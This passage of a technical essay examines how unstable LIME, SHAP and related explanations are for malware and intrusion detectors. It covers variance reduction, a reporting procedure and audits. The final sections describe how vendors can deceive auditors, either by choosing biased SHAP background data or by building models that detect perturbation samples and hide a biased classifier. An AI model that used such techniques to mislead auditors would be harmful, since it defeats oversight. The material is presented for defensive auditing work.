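The tests assume that the errors in different features' attributions are independent. Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge that KernelSHAP's errors can be mildly correlated, but found that the tests were still somewhat conservative. The tests may not be conservative for every detector. If the errors have a correlation of −1, as they do in the toy detector when the call and the permission are estimated from the same random orders, the test will certify too many rankings.

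### Testing features across several explanations

Gan and colleagues proposed MeTFA, which works with any attribution method. It explains about ten copies of the input, each with random noise added, and tests whether each feature's median attribution is above or below a threshold. It leaves features that fail both tests undecided. The test counts the attributions on each side of the threshold, so it doesn't assume they are normally distributed. With ten explanations and a 5% significance level, at least nine attributions must be on the same side for a feature to pass.

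MeTFA can also average the middle values for each feature. With RISE, which explains images by masking random parts of them, this cut the variation between explanations from 0.116 to about 0.05 but slightly reduced the fidelity score, from 0.401 to 0.374. With LEMNA on text classifiers, it improved both stability and fidelity. Using the median adds little to this benefit. In a test on gradients without any other noise, combining ten explanations this way gave a result that varied only about 6% less than their plain average.

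Adding noise suits images better than malware, because changing one string in an app can change what the app does. Researchers can measure run-to-run instability by applying MeTFA's test to repeated runs on the unaltered file. MeTFA tests each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, so with 135 features and ten runs, one or two features could pass by chance. Gan and colleagues note that MeTFA can hardly help an explainer with major faults, such as one that gives every feature the same value.

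### More precise Shapley estimates

Other methods get more precision from the same number of samples. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, use a simpler model whose Shapley values $\psi$ are known. The program estimates these values from the same samples as the detector's and uses the error to correct the detector's estimate:

$$\hat\phi_{\text{corrected}}=\hat\phi-c\,(\hat\psi-\psi)$$

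With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, about the same reduction as using five times as many samples. Goldwasser and Hooker report large reductions on several high-dimensional datasets with almost no extra computation. The gain depends on finding a simple model that behaves like the detector.

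Leverage SHAP, described by Musco and Witter in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), samples coalitions according to their leverage, which measures how much each can influence the regression. For Shapley values, this makes every coalition size equally likely. With 135 features, 1.5% of sampled coalitions keep or drop exactly one feature, compared with about 18% in KernelSHAP. The number of coalitions needed for a provably accurate estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of features.

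Musco and Witter also combine this with paired sampling, which scores each coalition together with its complement. Pairing each random order with its reverse illustrates why this helps. In the toy detector, the call comes after the permission in exactly one of the two orders, so every pair gives the exact attribution of 0.30.

In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a flexible model to the sampled scores, compute its Shapley values efficiently, and use random sampling to correct for what the model misses. In the best cases, this method's error is 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

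Better sampling of coalitions does nothing about the error from a small background sample, for which CTE and K-Means were only partial remedies.

### Fixed neighbourhoods and other versions of LIME

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes LIME's random sampling. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster containing the training record nearest to the input, and fits a linear model to the records in that cluster. Over ten runs on one test record per dataset, the Jaccard distance between DLIME's explanations was always 0. For LIME, the average distance ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 across three medical datasets and two types of model.

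Zafar and Khan did not measure fidelity, and it may be low. They used two clusters for every dataset, so the neighbourhood of an input contains half the training data on average. For the hepatitis data, that is about 32 patients for 20 features. The regression is also fitted to real records, in which features are correlated, so it may be unable to separate their effects. The method also requires the training data, which an outsider normally doesn't have.

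*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still uses DLIME for comparison, along with BayLIME, which adds a prior to LIME's regression. A stronger prior makes the weights more stable, but only because they depend less on the classifier's scores.

Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replaced LIME's linear model with decision trees or random forests to explain four intrusion detectors with 32 features. They used 5,000 samples per run and 30 runs per setting. The Jaccard similarity of the top ten features reached 0.99 in the best case, but was 0.71 for a decision tree fitted to Gaussian samples. The trial covered only three network records.

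The decision trees fitted the detectors' scores almost perfectly in many settings, whereas the linear model sometimes explained as little as 5% of their variation. But a deep tree can memorise the samples used to fit it, so a near-perfect fit on those samples is weak evidence of fidelity. A decision tree's importance scores also usually have no sign, so an analyst cannot tell whether a feature made the traffic look more or less like an attack.

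### Fixed seeds

Fixing the random seed reproduces the same explanation on every run, including any sampling errors in it. In the earlier example of two features with nearly equal weights, 24% of seeds give the wrong order, and an analyst who fixes one of those seeds will get the wrong order every time. Someone could also try 20 seeds and keep only the most convincing explanation, which would still be reproducible.

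Using the same draws for every file also prevents errors from averaging out across files. If an analyst explains 1,000 apps with one fixed background of 100 apps, the attribution of `SEND_SMS` in the earlier linear detector typically has an error of 0.025. The error is the same for every app that requests the permission, so averaging over the 1,000 apps does not reduce it. With a new background for each app, the error of the average would fall below 0.001. Shared draws are useful for comparing two files, however, because some of the error cancels out.

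Seeds are still worth recording, since they let a colleague check how an analyst obtained a result.

### Deterministic explainers

Deterministic explainers avoid run-to-run variance. Two of them, Integrated Gradients and LRP, also had some of the best fidelity scores in experiments by Warnecke and colleagues, so I think deterministic explainers are a better default than LIME, KernelSHAP or LEMNA for someone who has access to the neural network.

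Gradient-based methods require access to the model's parameters, and Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline. A vector of zeros makes sense for Drebin's features, where it represents an app with none of the strings, but for EMBER's features it would represent an impossible file whose byte frequencies add up to 0. Two analysts who use different baselines can get different lists of features, even if each analyst gets the same list on every run.

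More importantly, exact repetition is no evidence of fidelity. An explainer that always returns the same ten features may not depend on the classifier at all, like the image edge detector mentioned earlier. Its top-k overlap is 1, even after correcting for chance. All of its error is bias, and an analyst can detect it only with a test that uses the classifier, such as feature removal.

The published pseudocode for DLIME describes something similar. Its inputs are the training data, the record to explain and the length of the explanation, but no classifier, and it fits the regression to the distances between records. The paper's text describes fitting it to the classifier's predictions, so the pseudocode is probably a mistake. Still, a program that followed it literally would have scored perfectly on the same stability test.

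In tests on Jemaa and colleagues' intrusion detector, only SHAP gave identical explanations on every run, but its average rank-biased overlap with the formal explanations was 0.39, barely above LIME's 0.37.

### A report on one flagged file

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of explanations over several runs instead of a single one. For one flagged file, an analyst could do this as follows:

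1. Run the explainer 20 times on the unaltered file with different seeds and new background data. Record the settings, the seeds and the rule for choosing the background.
2. For each feature, calculate the mean attribution and its standard deviation, and count the runs in which the feature enters the top ten.
3. For each pair of features, calculate the difference between their attributions in every run. Treat their order as settled only if the mean difference is more than three standard errors from zero. This is stricter than the usual two because there are many pairs to compare.
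4. Start a new rank only where every feature above the line has a settled lead over every feature below it. Report the features between two lines as tied.
5. Remove the features with settled places from the input and query the detector again, to check that they matter.

In an example with invented numbers, an Android app with 40 strings scores 0.95, and the background apps score 0.07 on average.

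| Feature | Mean attribution | Standard deviation between runs | Runs in the top ten | Reported rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call that sends text messages | 0.212 | 0.020 | 20 | 1 |
| Permission to send text messages | 0.151 | 0.022 | 20 | 2–3 (tied) |
| Suspicious network address | 0.146 | 0.018 | 20 | 2–3 (tied) |
| Call that reads the device ID | 0.098 | 0.015 | 20 | 4 |
| Permission to receive text messages | 0.060 | 0.012 | 20 | 5–6 (tied) |
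| Launch when the phone starts | 0.055 | 0.014 | 20 | 5–6 (tied) |
| Permission to read contacts | 0.034 | 0.010 | 19 | 7 |
| Permission to use the camera | 0.022 | 0.010 | 13 | 8–16 (tied) |
| Call that loads extra code | 0.020 | 0.010 | 11 | 8–16 (tied) |
| Permission to write to storage | 0.018 | 0.010 | 10 | 8–16 (tied) |
| Call that opens a web page | 0.016 | 0.010 | 8 | 8–16 (tied) |
| Five other strings | 0.010 each | 0.010 each | 3 or 4 each | 8–16 (tied) |

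The permission to send text messages scores 0.005 higher on average than the network address. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.028 between runs, its standard error over 20 runs is $0.028/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.006. The difference is less than one standard error, so the two features are tied. If the true difference is 0.005, settling their order would take nearly 300 runs, which is hardly worthwhile because both features belong in the report either way.

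Comparing the features within each run also accounts for correlated errors, because the spread of the differences already includes their effect. The test at the end of the list needs more care. The camera permission has a settled lead over the five other strings, but the call that opens a web page does not, so the procedure puts all nine features in one group.

The analyst should therefore report seven features and say that the last three places vary among the other nine. The counts don't justify ranking those nine. A feature that enters the top ten in 13 of 20 runs could have a true rate between about 43% and 82%. Even for a feature that enters in all 20, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least 86%.

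For the last step, suppose that removing the seven features lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.21, while removing seven other strings chosen at random lowers it only to 0.92. The detector then depends on the listed features as a group. If the score instead stayed near 0.95 after the listed features were removed, the analyst should not use the list to explain the alarm, even if all 20 runs agreed on it.

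## Using unstable explanations in security analysis

How unstable an explanation can be and still be useful depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Researchers who count attribution signs over thousands of inputs can correct for some errors, but an analyst with a single alert usually cannot. An auditor must also consider that someone may have chosen the explanation to look good.

### Diagnosing evasion attacks

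In an evasion attack, someone changes a malicious input until the classifier labels it benign. Studies of such attacks usually report the share of inputs that succeed. Amich and Eshete wanted to know whether the individual changes were responsible for the evasion. They altered the feature vectors of malware samples, without building working files from them, and used LIME to explain the classifier's output for each altered vector. A change counted as helpful if the changed feature's attribution pointed towards "benign", and as an error if it still pointed towards "malicious", regardless of size. They did the same with SHAP for images of handwritten digits.

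Averaged over eight classifiers, 36% of the changes worked against the attack. In 45% of the samples, at most half of the changes helped, which Amich and Eshete treat as a weak correlation between the sample and its changes. They conclude that an attack's high success rate can make its changes seem more effective than they are.

These averages combine very different results. Five of the classifiers used 1,549 yes-or-no features that record what Windows programs did in a sandbox, and two used EMBER's features. In a second experiment, Amich and Eshete explained each input before changing it and altered only features whose sign suggested a change would help.

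| Data and classifier | Wrong-way changes | Wrong-way changes, features chosen by sign | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack, features chosen by sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, neural network | 33.0% | 14.2% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Sandbox, logistic regression | 38.9% | 6.0% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Sandbox, random forest | 60.7% | 51.3% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Sandbox, decision tree | 37.9% | 3.4% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
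| Sandbox, extra trees | 54.6% | 1.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| EMBER, boosted trees | 7.5% | 2.7% | 56.1% | 27.2% |
| EMBER, neural network | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Digits, neural network | 49.4% | 43.4% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

All the rates for wrong-way changes assume that the explainer returns the correct sign. Suppose that a share $e$ of the changes truly pushes the wrong way and that the explainer reverses each sign with probability $q$. The measured share is then

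$$m=e(1-q)+(1-e)q=e+q-2eq$$

If 5% of the changes are truly wrong and $q$ is 0.2, the measured share is 23%. The errors pull every measured share towards 50%, so they also lower any share above 50%. With the same $q$, the random forest's 60.7% would correspond to a true share of 68%.

Amich and Eshete did not measure $q$. The variation of about 1% between their SHAP runs, mentioned earlier, does not come from the malware data. A second run on each altered sample would be enough to estimate $q$. Two independent runs disagree on a sign with probability $2q(1-q)$, which gives $q$, and the corrected share is

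$$e=\frac{m-q}{1-2q}$$

For the average of 36%, the correction would be small unless the two runs disagreed often:

| Signs that differ between two runs | Sign error rate $q$ | Corrected share of wrong-way changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 36% |
| 9.5% | 0.05 | 34% |
| 18% | 0.10 | 33% |
| 32% | 0.20 | 27% |
| 42% | 0.30 | 15% |

This correction assumes that $q$ is the same for every change. In practice, signs flip most often for features that hardly affect the score, where it matters little whether a change was "wrong".

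As long as $q$ is below 0.5, the measured share cannot be smaller than $q$, so on EMBER LIME's signs were wrong for at most 4.9% of the changes with the neural network and 7.5% with the boosted trees. The sandbox results give no such limit. But sign errors could explain the whole difference only if they were far more common than on EMBER, because $q$ would have to be about 0.31 for the sandbox neural network to have a true share of only 5%.

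The 45% figure is harder to correct. If a sample has five changes, four of which truly help, and $q=0.2$, an explanation would show two or fewer helpful changes 15% of the time, and the sample would then count as weakly correlated. Features with zero attribution also lower the correlation, because they count as neither helpful nor wrong. After features were chosen by sign, only 1.2% of the changes to the extra-trees samples pushed the wrong way, yet 52% of the samples were still weakly correlated. At least a quarter of the changed features must therefore have had zero attribution. LIME assigns zero to every feature it leaves out of its short explanation, so this rate may depend on how many features the user asked it to report.

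(The published formula also can't be the one behind all the figures. It counts only samples that evade the classifier, but divides by all samples. For the boosted trees on EMBER, 95% of the samples were supposedly both evasive and strongly correlated, although only 44% evaded.)

### Evidence that the signs are informative

The second experiment provides the best evidence against the concern about sign errors. Choosing features by sign lowered accuracy under attack by 13.4 percentage points on average. If the signs were random, choosing by sign would be no better than choosing features at random.

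However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the signs, because choosing by sign also excludes features with an attribution of zero. Some of the gain may come from concentrating on features that affect the score at all. Choosing at random among the features with non-zero attributions could separate the two effects.

The drop in wrong-way changes is more direct evidence, because it shows that signs from an explanation before the attack predict signs from another explanation afterwards. The clearest case is logistic regression, where adding a given feature always moves the score in the same direction, whatever else the program does. Yet for 6% of the changes, the first explanation indicated that adding the feature would help and the second indicated that it had not, so one of the two must be wrong each time. If both explanations err equally often, $q$ is about 0.03 when half of the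 available features would really help and about 0.06 when nearly all of them would.

With an error rate in that range, the true share of wrong-way changes in the first experiment would be 37–38%, close to the measured 38.9%. The error rate may have been higher in that experiment, because it did not exclude features with weak effects, but most of the wrong-way changes for logistic regression were probably still real.

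The results for the random forest are much less clear. Choosing features by sign reduced its wrong-way changes only from 60.7% to 51.3%, although every altered sample then evaded it. The signs before and after the attack may both be correct, because adding one feature to a forest's input can change the effect of others, but they may also both be noise.

A defender with access to the detector can check how a change affects the score without an explainer, by undoing the change in the feature vector and comparing the two scores. This takes one query per change and involves no random draws. It can miss changes that duplicate each other, because undoing one leaves the other in place, so changes are also worth undoing in groups.

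### One explanation of one alert

Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, report that analysts commonly use explanations to decide which alerts to examine first and to dismiss false alarms quickly. Dismissing alarms is the riskier use when explanations vary between runs, because the analyst may stop investigating.

For an analyst with only one list of top features, the top-k overlap from repeated runs is the probability that a feature picked at random from that list would appear again in another run. For LIME, this probability was about 45% on Warnecke and colleagues' PDF detector and 4% on their detector that reads whole sequences of app instructions.

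A list with a 45% chance of repeating can still give an analyst leads. If it includes a suspicious network address, the analyst can look up the address, and the result does not depend on the explainer's random draws. A misleading entry wastes some of the analyst's time. For the instruction detector, the leads would rarely be worth following, since removing the listed instructions also had little effect on the score.

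A feature's absence from the list is much weaker evidence. Suppose the call that sends text messages enters the top ten in 60% of runs. An analyst who dismisses the alert when the call is missing would dismiss it 40% of the time after one run. If the call has to be missing from every run, that falls to 6% after three runs and 1% after five. An analyst needs the repeated runs described earlier to say which feature matters most.

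Researchers have measured how often feature lists change between runs, but not how often those changes lead analysts to wrong decisions, so the practical harm is unknown. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, warn that analysts may become confused if they query a system several times about the same sample and get different answers. They know of no systematic user study of explainable malware detection, and the only expert evaluation they found, by Bhusal and colleagues, had one participant. In Nadeem and colleagues' survey of the wider security literature, 58% of the studies aimed to assist people who use a model, but only 14% of the literature included user studies, with a median of eight participants.

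Li and Gadyatskaya suggest combining several explainers as a possible solution. This could reduce random error if the explainers estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, the combined list may be more stable but harder to interpret, because an average of a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value doesn't measure what either method measures.

### Routing files by the stability of their explanations

If explanations vary more for files that the detector misclassifies, a system could send files with unstable explanations to an analyst and process the rest automatically. *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) proposes a similar malware triage system, which would treat stable explanations as a sign of reliability and route files with unstable ones differently.

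The system that Nti tested does not do this. It accepts a prediction automatically only if it meets five conditions:

- The probability of the predicted class is at least 0.90.
- The normalised entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, is at most 0.50.
- The two highest class probabilities differ by at least 0.20.
- At most a quarter of the models in a pool disagree with the majority.
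- The variance of the models' probabilities is at most 0.05.

The prediction must also pass a conformal test, which compares its probability with those of labelled calibration files. The system records the stability of explanations as a diagnostic, but the routing rule does not use it.

With two classes, the first condition makes the next two redundant, because a probability of 0.90 already implies a difference of 0.80 between the class probabilities and an entropy of 0.47 bits. The rule therefore depends on the detector's confidence and on agreement between models.

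On 152,000 test cases from three datasets, the rule accepted 93.12% of the predictions, of which 99.864% were correct, and sent the rest to review. The hardest dataset, BCCC, makes up only about 5% of these cases. The rule accepted 60% of the BCCC predictions, and 97.2% of those were correct. Accepting every BCCC prediction would have given an accuracy of 88.4%, about the same as labelling every file malicious. The rule identified many of the doubtful predictions, but the result shows the value of confidence and model agreement, not of explanation stability.

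Nti's diagnostic compares the top SHAP features of an input with those of a slightly altered copy, which tests robustness rather than run-to-run instability. For tree models, the system uses TreeSHAP where possible, and TreeSHAP has no run-to-run instability.

Adversarial changes to a neural network's input flipped 12.5% of its predictions, while the average overlap between the original and new explanations was 0.95 for the top five features and 0.9875 for the top ten. These averages don't show whether the explanations that changed belonged to the predictions that flipped, information a routing rule would need. All three figures could also come from a test on only eight files, with one flipped prediction.

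One could test the original idea by rerunning a sampling explainer on every accepted file and checking whether files with the least stable explanations are misclassified more often than other files with equally confident predictions. The existing rule accepted about 141,500 predictions, about 190 of them wrong. Sending another 5% of the accepted predictions to review at random would catch about ten errors, so sending the 5% with the least stable explanations would be worthwhile only if it caught clearly more than ten.

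Sending files to analysts when their top-k features overlap little between runs might not pick out the uncertain predictions. Hwang and colleagues found that confident predictions sometimes had less stable feature rankings than uncertain ones, probably because their attributions were small and close together. If the same holds for malware detectors, this rule could fill the review queue with ordinary benign files. A rule based on how much the weights or signs of the main features vary might avoid this, but it would need to be tested separately.

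### Averages over many files

An auditor wants to know what a detector relies on in general, for example whether it uses features unrelated to security. The auditor can average attributions over many files, which removes much of the random error as long as each file gets its own random draws.

Averaging over many files reduces the error in signed attributions, but many summaries of feature importance average absolute values, in which positive and negative errors do not cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, a feature that the detector does not use would have an average absolute attribution of 0.016, however many files the auditor includes. A feature with a true attribution of 0.01 in every file would have an average of 0.018, so the two would look almost equally important, even though their signed averages, 0 and 0.01, would be easy to tell apart.

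Signed averages have a different weakness, since a feature that raises some scores and lowers others can average to zero. An auditor can avoid both problems by running the explainer twice on each file with independent draws, multiplying the feature's two attributions, and averaging the products across files. The errors in the two runs are unrelated, so they cancel on average, and the average product estimates the mean squared attribution. This removes only random error, so if the explainer has the same bias on every file, that bias remains in the average.

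Random error also matters when an auditor uses attributions to judge how easily an attacker could evade a detector. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) tested whether detectors with more evenly spread attributions are harder to evade. They reasoned that an attacker can change only a few features without breaking an app, so a detector that relies on many features should lose less of its score.

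Researchers trained five classifiers on Drebin's features and computed attributions for 1,000 malicious apps. With Gradient×Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, how evenly the attributions were spread across features correlated with robustness on the original Drebin data. On one of the two evenness measures, the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 across classifiers. On apps from 2014 to 2016, it was between 0.18 and 0.61 for the four linear classifiers. Integrated Gradients was similarly informative.

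More even plain gradients did not indicate greater robustness. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every app, so it cannot show that one app is harder to disguise than another. For the nonlinear classifier on the newer apps, more even gradients went with less robustness (a correlation of −0.78 on the same measure).

All three explainers are deterministic, and the result does not automatically carry over to LIME or KernelSHAP, because sampling noise makes attributions look more even. The second measure used by Melis and colleagues shows why. It divides the average absolute attribution by the largest one:

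$$\mathcal E=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_i|}{\max_i|\phi_i|}$$

where $m$ is the number of features considered. Take an app with 40 strings, of which four have an attribution of 0.20 and the others have none. Its evenness is 0.10. If each attribution has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the measured evenness rises to about 0.16. The detector still relies on four strings, but it looks less dependent on them. Averaging this measure over more apps does not help, whereas averaging the attributions over several runs before calculating it does.

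### Choosing the background data

An auditor may not control every part of an explanation. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that lets an auditor query its model but supplies the data for the SHAP calculation. To hide how strongly the model depends on a sensitive feature, such as gender, the company leaves the model unchanged and selects the background records.

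The linear Android detector used earlier shows how this could work in malware analysis. Suppose the vendor wants to reduce the attribution of `SEND_SMS`, which is about 0.76 when one background app in ten requests the permission. If the vendor draws 1,000 random sets of 100 background apps and keeps the set that gives the lowest attribution, the attribution falls only to about 0.67. If the vendor instead picks 100 apps that all request the permission, the attribution falls to zero.

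An auditor might notice the second choice because these apps would tend to have higher scores. The vendor could then choose apps that request the permission but have lower weights elsewhere, so that their scores look normal. The attributions must still add up to the same total, so credit moves from the permission to other features.

Laberge and colleagues turn this choice into an optimisation problem. An interventional SHAP value is an average over background records, so the company can calculate what each record $z_j$ contributes to the attribution of the sensitive feature $s$. It then looks for sampling weights $\omega_j$ that minimise

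$$\beta\sum_j\omega_j\,\phi_s(z_j)+\lambda\,W(\mathcal B,\mathcal B_\omega)$$

Here $\beta$ is the sign of the original attribution, so the first term shrinks the attribution's size. $W$ measures the distance between the model's scores on the original background $\mathcal B$ and on the reweighted one $\mathcal B_\omega$, and $\lambda$ controls how closely the scores must match.

They tried 46 such attacks on four datasets used in fairness research, with samples of 200 records. The attacks reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on the other two. In one example on income data, gender moved from the most negative attribution to sixth place. The auditor used two statistical tests to compare the scores of the supplied records with those of the full data, and consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

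Repeatedly drawing random samples and keeping the best one achieved less than deliberately weighting the samples for the same computing time. This comparison separates ordinary sampling error from deliberate selection. Random samples stay close to the true average, which limits the gain from trying many of them. Deliberately weighted samples have a different average, and making them larger only brings the result closer to it.

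Repeating the calculation would not expose the selection either, because an auditor who applies an exact explainer to the supplied records gets the company's numbers every time. A reproducible result therefore shows that the company calculated it correctly, but doesn't show whether the company chose the data fairly.

The experiments do not include a malware detector, although Laberge and colleagues believe that the weakness can extend to safety and security. Their auditor also had little information, seeing the model's scores for all the records but the features of only the supplied ones. In the Android example, an auditor who knew how common the permission was in the full collection would immediately notice that it appeared in all 100 background apps instead of about ten. A more careful selection would be harder to spot, so it is safer if the auditor draws the background data.

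In the version of the SHAP software that Laberge and colleagues examined, several explainers use only 100 randomly selected rows if the user supplies a background file with more than that. The auditor should therefore check how many rows the explainer used.

### Detectors built to mislead explainers

A vendor can also change the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that many of the artificial records created by perturbation look different from real data. They trained a classifier to recognise such records and used it to choose between two others. The combined model used a biased classifier that depended only on a sensitive feature such as race, but switched to a harmless classifier that ignored this feature when a record looked artificial. LIME and SHAP query the model mostly with artificial records, so their explanations largely described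 the harmless classifier.

LIME ranked the harmless feature first for all test records on two datasets and for 91% on the third. In one explanation, the coefficient for race changed from −0.42 to 0, and the harmless feature received 0.42. SHAP was harder to mislead. An attack using one harmless feature moved importance away from the sensitive feature for 84–100% of records. When the attack used two, the sensitive feature lost first place for only 67% and 71% of records on the two datasets tested.

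The combined model aimed at SHAP agreed with the biased classifier on only 75–91% of real records, compared with 100% for the version aimed at LIME. A malware vendor could hardly accept a detector that changed 9–25% of its decisions, so the attack on LIME seems more realistic. These experiments used data on crime and credit, and a malware detector might be easier or harder to adapt.

Perturbation samples in security can be easy to recognise, such as the unrealistic apps and impossible network connections described earlier. Rerunning the explainer would not reveal the deception, because each run queries the detector with the same kind of artificial input. The explanations could agree perfectly across runs and still describe behaviour that real files never trigger.

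In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the crime data and got almost identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP weight. As the classifier that detects artificial records improved, the combined explanation still identified the sensitive feature in more cases than either method alone. But they tested it only against models built to mislead LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair test would need a model built to mislead the combination.

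Multiplying the weights also discards information. Two negative weights give a positive product, and the product is zero if either method assigns the feature zero weight. An attacker who hides a feature completely from one explainer would therefore hide it from the combination.

More realistic perturbation samples would make this deception harder, because the model could not distinguish them from real inputs so easily. In tests by Slack and colleagues, the sensitive feature still ranked first in the explanations when the classifier used to detect artificial records was inaccurate. An auditor could compare explanations from ordinary and realistic samples and investigate any large difference. Such a difference would not prove deception, since a detector that was not built to deceive can also behave oddly on impossible inputs. The auditor would then need to test the detector on real files with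 the suspected feature and similar files without it.
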